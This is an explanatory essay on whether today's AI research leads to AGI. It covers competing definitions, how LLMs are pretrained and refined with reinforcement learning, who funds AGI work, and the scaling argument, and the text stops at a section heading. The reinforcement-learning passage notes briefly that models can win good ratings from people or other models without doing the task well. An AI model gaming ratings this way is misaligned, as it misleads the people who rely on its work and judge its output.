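# Whether today's AI research is on a path to artificial general intelligence, and how to judge

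## What AGI means and how the leading AI systems are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The term spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had focused too narrowly on programs that did one thing well, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Most of the money and talent in AI now goes into one approach to AGI. Engineers train a very large neural network on text, images and code that people made, improve it by trial and error, and then let it reason at length and use tools. Researchers disagree on whether this approach leads to AGI, needs a few more inventions, or must be replaced.

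Forecasters disagree about whether the current approach to AI is enough to reach AGI. Those who think it is can extrapolate from spending and computing power, while those who think an invention is missing have no trend to extrapolate and must guess when someone will have the idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mostly by language models and checked by the researchers, calls this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. It links the belief that today's architecture suffices with incremental improvements to AGI arriving between the late 2020s and early 2030s, and the belief that the architecture will hit fundamental limits to the 2050s or later. Under the more sceptical belief, it suggests that a country invest in diverse approaches to AI.

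### Three definitions

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The two remarks conflict less than they seem to, because whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition.

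OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must be able to do many kinds of work without a person directing each step. The definition doesn't specify which tasks count, or whether "most" refers to tasks, working hours or wages. A system could meet the definition and still be useless in a large minority of jobs.

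*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter wording. It asked 2,778 AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to set aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to judge whether the machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them. This wording adds price and requires "every" task instead of "most", so a machine that fell short on a single task would not qualify. Small changes of wording matter a great deal here. Respondents gave even odds of reaching the milestone by 2047 when the survey asked about all tasks, but by 2116 when it asked about all occupations.

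Both definitions concern what a system can do. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, is more interested in how it came to be able to do it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, and he corrects for three quantities:

- priors, the knowledge that a system has before it starts;
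- experience, the amount of practice it gets;
- generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the tasks depart from that practice.

By Chollet's definition, if two systems have similar priors and a similar amount of practice on tasks that were not announced in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The definition accounts for priors and practice because developers with unlimited amounts of either can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task, without showing how well it would learn the next one. Chollet sets no threshold for general intelligence. He treats generality as a matter of degree and uses humans as the reference point.

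Suppose a company with unlimited funds hires practitioners of one job after another, records millions of worked cases for each job, and trains a single system on all of them until it beats professionals at nine tenths of all paid work without supervision. That system would meet OpenAI's definition. Then a new trade appears, such as repairing a machine that did not exist last year. A human apprentice learns it in a month from a manual and a foreman, but the system needs another few million recorded cases, which nobody has. On Chollet's measure, the system falls far below the apprentice, however many skills it has. It also fails the survey's test, both because it does not beat professionals at the remaining tenth of paid work and because "every task", read literally, includes learning an unfamiliar job in a month. Since learning is a cognitive task, the system also falls short of AGI in the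 broad sense given at the start.

Conversely, a machine that learned as fast as a bright child but knew only what the child knows would do well by Chollet's standard, yet could not hold a job.

Which verdict should matter depends on what one wants to predict. The imagined system would overturn the labour market, so an economist has good reason to take it seriously. It is much less clear whether it could do scientific research by itself, because new research problems come with no recorded cases. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies a similar test to real systems, checking the claim that they are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several types of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under those based on skill acquisition or psychological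 testing, and it remained undecided under the economic ones because there was too little evidence that the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today, but their disagreement on the same evidence is harder to dismiss.

### From raw text to a working model

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and a number called a weight (or parameter) sets the strength of each connection between them. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It feeds the network examples, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network for images, the early layers come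 to detect edges and the deeper layers whole objects. "Deep learning" refers to this stacking of layers, and "compute" to the amount of calculation used to train or run a network.

The leading systems are large language models (LLMs). Many people now use "AGI" and "LLM" interchangeably, a confusion that Wang (2007) warns against in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction he still updates. An LLM is one kind of machine, whereas AGI is a goal. Engineers first train an LLM, which is a network, to predict the next piece of text, called a token. Each token is a word or a fragment of one, though software can also cut images and sound into tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

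The error in training follows directly from these probabilities. If the text is x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the training program tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Suppose the text is "The capital of Peru is Lima". A model that gave "Lima" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of about 3.0 at that token (using natural logarithms), while one that gave it 0.6 has a loss of about 0.5. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives "Lima" a higher probability next time.

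Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which first turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. In "The surgeon thanked the nurse because she had found the clamp", attention may give "nurse" a large share when processing "she", and the numbers at "she" then carry information about the nurse. A small network then processes the numbers at each position. After many such layers, the model uses the numbers at the last position to compute probabilities for the next token. The model's weights determine how the scoring and mixing work. They stay fixed, but the model computes new shares for each text, so it can respond to sentences that nobody has written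 before.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The weights start out random, and the training program adjusts all of them as it runs through trillions of tokens of mostly human-made data. The loss falls with some regularity as developers add compute, data and parameters, a pattern known as scaling laws. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports two opinions on what this training achieves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He concludes that AGI arrived with the first language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. They are talking about different abilities, and a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. Bach is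 talking about sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a system needs to learn something. Agüera y Arcas is talking about generalisation, meaning success on problems that differ from those in the training data.

A newly pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers, which changes its weights again.

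The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. It works best on tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and 8 are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for the rest, the average reward is 8/64, or 0.125. In a common form of the method, each successful attempt then gets a score of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. The model produces the reasoning itself, so developers don't have to supply it, and the checker checks only the final result. No such checker exists for a business plan or a novel, so developers use ratings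 from people or other models, and it is easier to get a good rating from them without doing the task well.

### What happens when the model runs

The two remaining ingredients do not change the model's weights. A model can write out hundreds or thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers. A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so a longer chain of reasoning lets it do more calculation on a hard problem, and the written steps also serve as working memory. Bengio and his co-authors report that improvements previously came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. Pretraining still contributes, however. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model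 behave as its developers intend).

An agent is a model that acts through tools. Software around the model, called a harness, passes the model's output to a web browser or a command line, returns the result as new tokens, and repeats the loop until the task ends. The harness also controls what the model keeps from one step to the next. This can change scores greatly even when the weights stay the same, as they did in two runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent when the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and 99.9 per cent when a custom harness preserved it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026).

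After release, a model's weights normally stay the same. If a user explains her office's filing system to it, the explanation becomes part of the tokens of that conversation and influences every later answer there, but the next conversation starts from the same weights as before. A harness can save notes to a file and feed them back in later, and developers can train and release a new version, but the model does not get better at her job as a new colleague would over six months. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement from new experience after training, without losing earlier skills. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *A Definition of AGI*, which adapted tests of human cognition to AI. The tests covered ten domains, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, though both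 models are now old, and long-term memory storage stood out among the deficits. The views below differ partly on whether saved notes are an adequate substitute for changing weights.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Will the current approach get to AGI?" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

*Does scaling alone suffice?* Scaling means improving a system by adding compute, data or parameters without changing the method. Answering yes means that the recipe just described would reach AGI if scaled up.

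*Would the current approach be enough with future additions?* These might include a better memory or a way to update weights safely after release. They would be added to the same core, a pretrained transformer further trained with reinforcement learning.

*Will today's leading labs reach AGI by any method?* The leading labs are the few companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The question is about organisations, so the answer could still be yes if a lab abandoned the transformer.

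A researcher can consistently doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI, yet expect the current approach to succeed with additions and the leading labs to get there. She might think that a system that cannot learn on the job will never match a capable human, however large it is, but that continual learning is a solvable engineering problem and the solution will fit onto existing models. Since the leading labs have the compute and the staff, she might expect them to find the solution or quickly copy it from whoever does. Somebody else might reject the whole approach and still bet on the same labs because they have the resources to change course. A third person might believe in scaling but expect a newcomer or a government to reach AGI first. The only logical constraint is that anyone who thinks scaling alone suffices must also think the approach suffices with additions, since the number of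 additions can be zero.

Scaling existing methods and adding new ones are hard to tell apart in practice. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers was itself an addition to pretraining, and once it worked, developers scaled it. An optimist can count the resulting gains as a success for scaling, while a sceptic can count them as proof that scaling was not enough on its own. Sarma and his co-authors run into this difficulty when they ask whether scaling existing architectures will be enough or whether fundamentally new approaches will be required. They count "incremental architectural improvements" as scaling and "targeted innovations" as new approaches. The researcher with her continual-learning module could fall into either group, depending on whether her module is described as an improvement or an innovation.

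Most of the debate is between five views. The first is that scaling up the current approach, with routine refinements, will be enough. The second is that a few inventions are missing and the leading labs will find them. The third is that machines must learn from the world through video, sensors and action, rather than from text, to acquire a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. The fourth is that AI needs symbols, programs or brain-like structure. These could be part of neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs, or of designs for a whole mind, such as Soar, one of the older projects that Wang describes. The fifth and most sceptical view is that no present method can produce AGI, and that nobody has yet had the decisive ideas, if there are any.

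## Who is trying to build AGI: companies, universities, governments and militaries

In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, tried to list every project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45, most at universities or companies. Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT was released, when no single approach had most of the funding, so they give a baseline for how far the field has concentrated since.

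### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

Fitzgerald and her co-authors built the second list by starting from the first, reading three years of the field's journal and conference proceedings, taking suggestions from readers, and running keyword searches on Google, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). They included a project if it called itself an AGI project or did research towards human-level AI, and if it had shown some public activity in the previous three years. Projects that did only deep learning also had to say explicitly that they were trying to build AGI, because they would otherwise have made up most of the list. The list therefore includes OpenAI and DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, as well as projects that appear to be one person's hobby.

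The rise from 45 to 72 mostly reflects better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the second list, 24 had already been active in 2017, and a recount with the new methods put the 2017 total at 70. The real change over three years was a modest shift from universities to private companies:

| Type of institution | Projects in 2017 (recount) | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | 32 | 39 |
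| University | 21 | 15 |
| Listed company | 6 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 4 | 7 |

A few projects belong to two types, so the columns add up to slightly more than 70 and 72.

Of the 72 projects, 32 were based in the United States, five in China and four in Britain. China took part in nine projects, six of which also involved the United States, which suggests the two countries were collaborating more than racing.

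Nine projects had some military connection. Most had basic research grants from bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, or the Office of Naval Research. But Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and a company spun off from Soar advertised military applications. Two other projects had no military connection, and the survey could not determine whether the remaining 61 did.

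Fitzgerald and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They used only public information and searched mainly in English. Six of the projects they dated back to 2017 had no public presence that year, so they infer that about six more may have been invisible in 2020. They excluded secret military programmes from the survey.

Counting projects also gives a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind. In 2020, thirty of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer. Only four had about fifty or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation efforts based in Switzerland, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Both brain projects have since closed, while DeepMind and OpenAI have grown into leading labs. None of today's best-funded AGI projects is trying to copy the brain.

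### Companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips and models, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself.

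The spending behind this work is still rising. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend another $88.1 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

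These sums include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so they don't measure spending on AGI. A cloud company also earns rent on a data centre whether or not its tenant builds anything general. OpenAI has AGI in its charter, and DeepMind has pursued it since its founding, but both also use much of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models), instead of relying on chip ownership. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute is probably outside the top labs, though OpenAI and Anthropic are adding it faster than the world as a whole.

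Start-ups pursuing other methods also have money, but on a much smaller scale. Advanced Machine Intelligence, which the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun founded to build world models, announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026. World Labs, which works on models of three-dimensional space, started with $230 million in 2024. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, the four big spenders together spend $1 billion about every ten and a half hours.

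How much the funding gap between start-ups and leading labs matters depends on which view of the path to AGI is right. If a few good researchers can show that a new method works using a few hundred chips, $1 billion is plenty. If the method's value shows only at the scale of a leading model, a start-up must either raise far more or sell itself to someone with the compute. A leading lab could also spend one per cent of its own budget on the same idea.

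Big AI budgets depend on investors' patience. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's owner, lost almost $500 billion of market value in one day in late October, after its advertising growth slowed while its spending plans stayed high. In the same quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment, but this year they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua. A long fall in share prices could therefore slow scaling even if scaling works.

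### Universities

If five companies own 71 per cent of AI compute, as Epoch's figures indicate, the world's universities have only part of the remaining 29 per cent. They share it with xAI, the smaller cloud companies, every Chinese buyer and every government, and their part is spread over thousands of departments. A professor can train a small language model, or study a large one that a company has released, but cannot train a model to rival those of the leading labs.

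Universities take other approaches, as the projects in GCRI's survey show. Soar at the University of Michigan and ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon are cognitive architectures, designs with separate parts for memory, perception and decision. Pei Wang's NARS at Temple University is a reasoning system designed to work with too little knowledge and time. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, at the Australian National University, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No machine could carry out that calculation in full, but mathematicians can still use the definition to prove things about what an ideal learner would do.

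Academics are also more likely to work on AGI for its own sake. Of the 15 university projects in 2020, 12 stated intellectual goals, whereas 26 of the 45 corporate projects said they wanted to benefit humanity. Only three projects of any kind stated profit as a goal, but Fitzgerald and her co-authors took such statements at face value and warn that more companies surely want profit than say so. The university projects also depended heavily on individuals. Several ended when their leader retired or moved on, and Fitzgerald's team expected more to end as senior professors left.

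What universities lack most is the computing power to test their ideas at full scale. Suppose a doctoral student finds a learning rule that beats the standard transformer by a wide margin on a small network. Many such advantages shrink or vanish as networks grow, and she cannot find out whether hers does. A leading lab can, but it has little reason to spend millions of dollars on an outsider's idea while its own method keeps improving. No university method has overtaken LLMs, but hardly any have been tested at full scale, so this is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

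### Governments

Only two of the projects GCRI identified in 2020 were run entirely within a government, and both were Chinese. China still has the most explicit state programme for AGI, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has described in two studies. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the West, where private companies have bet nearly everything on LLMs. They write that the Chinese state funds LLMs and several alternatives at once, so it would have other options if LLMs fell short.

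Some Chinese institutes are pursuing alternatives to LLMs. Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) because he thinks LLMs are a dead end. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zeng Yi's laboratory is building an AGI platform from networks that imitate the timing of signals between neurons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is pursuing several approaches. Its former director, Huang Tiejun, names three paths to AGI and expects all three to be needed: models trained on big data, "embodied" systems that learn by acting in an environment, and emulation of the brain.

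City plans show a similar but uneven mixture. In May 2023 Beijing's government published five measures on large models and general AI. Four were about LLMs, and the fifth, on "new paths", covered embodied AI, brain-inspired AI and the theory of general intelligence. Haidian, the Beijing district where more than 90 companies were developing large models, followed in April 2024 with a three-year plan for embodied AI.

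It is hard to tell from this how far China has diversified. Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers that linked AGI with LLMs, reviewed 63 of them, and picked out 24 that tackled the models' shortcomings. Several of those are about better prompts, learning from examples in the prompt, or more efficient ways to adapt a trained model. These papers try to improve LLMs, and Western laboratories publish similar work every week. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thinks human-level AI must be embodied, but also that scaling "still has a long way to go". The evidence shows that the state funds other routes and that leading Chinese scientists doubt LLMs are enough, but it does not show how funding is split between LLMs and the alternatives.

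The most ambitious of the other routes is in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two efforts in the same technology zone. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the electronics company Huawei began building a general AI platform for the city's industry. The platform includes Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and other data. In 2022, a Peking University institute with Zhu as chief scientist followed with a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which artificial agents interact. A colleague of Zhu's said in March 2025 that the simulator held millions of simulated people. The developers want to use real data from the city to make the AI more capable, then use the more capable AI to run the city better, and repeat the cycle until it produces AGI.

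These descriptions call for caution, partly because they come from the people building the system. The uses they mention, such as monitoring population flows, would also appeal to a local government with no interest in AGI. The hardware is modest too. Wuhan's AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic usual in AI, it equals about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 30 exaflops projected for the whole city in 2025 would equal about 30,000, still far below what a leading lab uses, so Wuhan is not a hidden centre of scaling. That may not matter to the developers, who hope to learn from "small data".

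China's most visible success in AI since January 2025 has come from LLMs, the other half of its portfolio. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also aims at AGI, showed that it could build strong LLMs with less compute than its American rivals. By mid-2026, open Chinese models were an estimated three to seven months behind the best American ones, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026). The alternatives to LLMs still had state backing, since China's main science foundation included simulations like Wuhan's in its January 2025 guide to AGI research.

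The United States has no public programme that resembles Wuhan's. Its Genesis Mission, begun by executive order in November 2025, has the Department of Energy connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific datasets so that researchers can train models on them and have AI agents propose and test hypotheses. It aims to speed up discovery in fields such as fusion and materials, and AGI is not a stated goal. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for European companies and researchers. The four American companies spend more than that in two weeks.

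In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use the new term for hypothetical systems well beyond human ability, so federal documents from late 2026 can seem to describe programmes that do not exist.

### Militaries

Armed forces fund advanced AI research, buy finished models, and study what AGI would mean for them. Headlines about a military "pursuing AGI" tend not to distinguish between these activities.

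The research money has often gone to ideas outside the mainstream. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, begun in 2017, worked on continual learning, which today's models lack. A later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, is meant to let engineers check what an autonomous system will do. Both address problems that matter for AGI, but DARPA set them up to get dependable machines for particular military jobs. The same was true of most grants in GCRI's survey, and the researchers who received them generally had scientific goals of their own.

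The Pentagon's bigger activity by far is buying AI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial models. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said at an event covered by MeriTalk that up to 2 million people a week were using the site by September 2026. He said the department had perhaps 80,000 AI users before the launch. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) describes several contracts with AI companies over the previous year or so. Agreements in 2026 also put commercial models on classified networks.

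This makes the Pentagon dependent on its suppliers. It fell out with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) recounts that a presidential memorandum in June told defence and intelligence agencies to change their purchasing rules within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Some senators also worry about the dependence. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports on an October bill that would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

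The study of AGI is the newest of the three activities and the smallest. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress passed the idea that December under a vaguer name, in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). (The NDAA is the annual defence act.) The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It must:

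- write a policy for adopting and controlling systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- forecast which technologies could lead there;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against its use;
- work out how commanders could keep oversight of such systems and override them.

The list of technologies to forecast covers several of the disputed paths to AGI. It includes today's leading models, world models, agents, cognitive science, and neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates neurons), so Congress evidently wanted the Pentagon to plan for more than LLMs.

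The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public, and the committee expires at the end of that year. It is doubtful that the committee will achieve much. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months, so it could meet as few as three or four times before reporting. The law required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June there was no public sign that this had happened. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes a March letter pressing the defence secretary on the committee's importance. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have made preparing for AGI a standing duty of the Pentagon's AI office.

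That office now has a name that is easy to misunderstand. After the president's order on terminology, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes, contracts and partnerships continued as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. They include the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence and help commanders follow a battle. In November, Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technological milestone. However, the office's redesigned website dropped the names of all but two of its leaders, and spokespeople would not say who was running Maven. The new name is not evidence of secret research, but outsiders now have less information to help them look for it.

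### Could a secret military project be ahead?

Governments have built remarkable technology in secret before, so it is worth checking whether a military already has something better than the commercial models. This is easiest to check for a project that follows the current approach, because training and running large models requires resources that are hard to hide.

A secret cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would have been among the world's largest in 2024 but would not stand out today. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion. With servers and cooling, each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. To be ahead in late 2026, a project would need several times as much.

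Public budgets are too small to include this. The Pentagon's request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, but most of that was for drones, ships and vehicles and the software to run them. Only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation. The four big companies together spend that much in about two hours. Classified budgets are large enough to hide $3 billion, but hiding $100 billion would be much harder.

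Records of chip sales would probably reveal a secret buyer as big as Microsoft. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI combines such disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' own accounts to work out who owns the chips. This method would not reveal our $3 billion cluster, because the estimates are uncertain by more than that and the other half of Nvidia's sales goes to many smaller customers.

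Satellite images can show buildings and power supplies, but not what they are for. The US defence act for 2026 provides for data centres on military bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), so a new one there would not be unusual.

Staff are probably the scarcest resource. When the Pentagon's AI office opened in 2022, it expected to have 200 to 300 people and a budget of about $500 million (Federal News Network, *DoD names CIO as acting official to deliver ‘end-to-end’ integration*, 2022). It lost many senior and technical people in 2025. Government auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).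 Neither office would house a secret laboratory, so this is only indirect evidence that the department struggles to attract the kind of people such a laboratory would need by the hundred. If hundreds of researchers left the leading labs together, their colleagues would notice.

The Pentagon's behaviour as a customer also suggests that it does not have a better model of its own. If it did, it would have less reason to hurry commercial models onto its classified networks, or to let a dispute over a supplier's terms become public. Secrecy could explain some of this, since a small group might keep the better model to itself while everyone else used the commercial ones, but then the rest of the armed forces would get little benefit from it.

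The evidence makes it unlikely that the US military has used American companies' own method to get ahead of them. A government could more easily get ahead of the public through secret early access to a model that a company has built but not released.

China is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats Chinese customers as a single group, so it cannot show whether an army laboratory has some of their chips. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, points out that China runs models it does not release, and that the gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Chinese companies also work closely with the state, so a secret project could use their compute instead of buying its own. A military that stole a leading model's weights would catch up at once, without training a model itself,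 but it would then need its own compute and researchers to pull ahead.

This evidence is of little use for detecting a project that does not depend on scale. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has published, and that idea would run on a few hundred chips, a dozen people could have it without showing up in Nvidia's accounts or satellite images. There is no sign that any such group exists. But confidence that there is no secret AGI project rests partly on the belief that AGI takes enormous amounts of compute, which is itself disputed.

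## The view that scaling up the current approach will be enough

The people most convinced that AGI requires enormous amounts of compute also tend to think it requires little else. They expect developers to reach AGI by running pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning at a large enough scale, with small engineering refinements along the way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by extrapolating from past growth in compute. GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a few coherent sentences, and GPT-4, released in 2023, could write like a good high-school student. He estimated that effective compute (raw compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) grew between 30,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected it to grow roughly another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, and thought a second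 jump of that size could lead to AGI.

The sum is only as good as the assumption that compute caused the first jump and will cause the next.

### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of scaling usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a DARPA speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes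 and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features have replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan projects as if the available compute will stay the same, and on that assumption building in human knowledge is the quickest way to get ahead. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, compute becomes far cheaper. The hand-built knowledge then stops helping and can get in the way, because it complicates the system. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more compute.

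Progress has still required new ideas. Somebody had to invent the transformer, and Sutton himself notes that vision networks still have convolution built in, a design that applies the same small filter across the whole image. Supporters of scaling can accept this, because the ideas that lasted were the ones that let systems use more compute, and they think the field now has enough of those.

Sutton, however, doubts that LLMs are the next example of his lesson. In his essay he calls for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and pretraining on human text gives a model what people have discovered. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake LLMs. Defenders of LLMs reply that engineers don't write the knowledge into the weights; a general learning method extracts it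 from data, and reinforcement learning then adds trial and error. The essay supports both readings, so it is better evidence for general methods than for LLMs in particular.

More recent results also support the case for scaling. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had earlier proposed the Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader must work out what "it" refers to. By 2019 the best language models solved about 90 per cent of these puzzles. Sceptics reply that the puzzles needed less common sense than Levesque thought,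 and they are probably right. Scaling may also still fail to produce some ability that nobody has tested properly, but confident claims that it will never produce a particular ability deserve less trust than they did in 2012.

### What scaling laws predict

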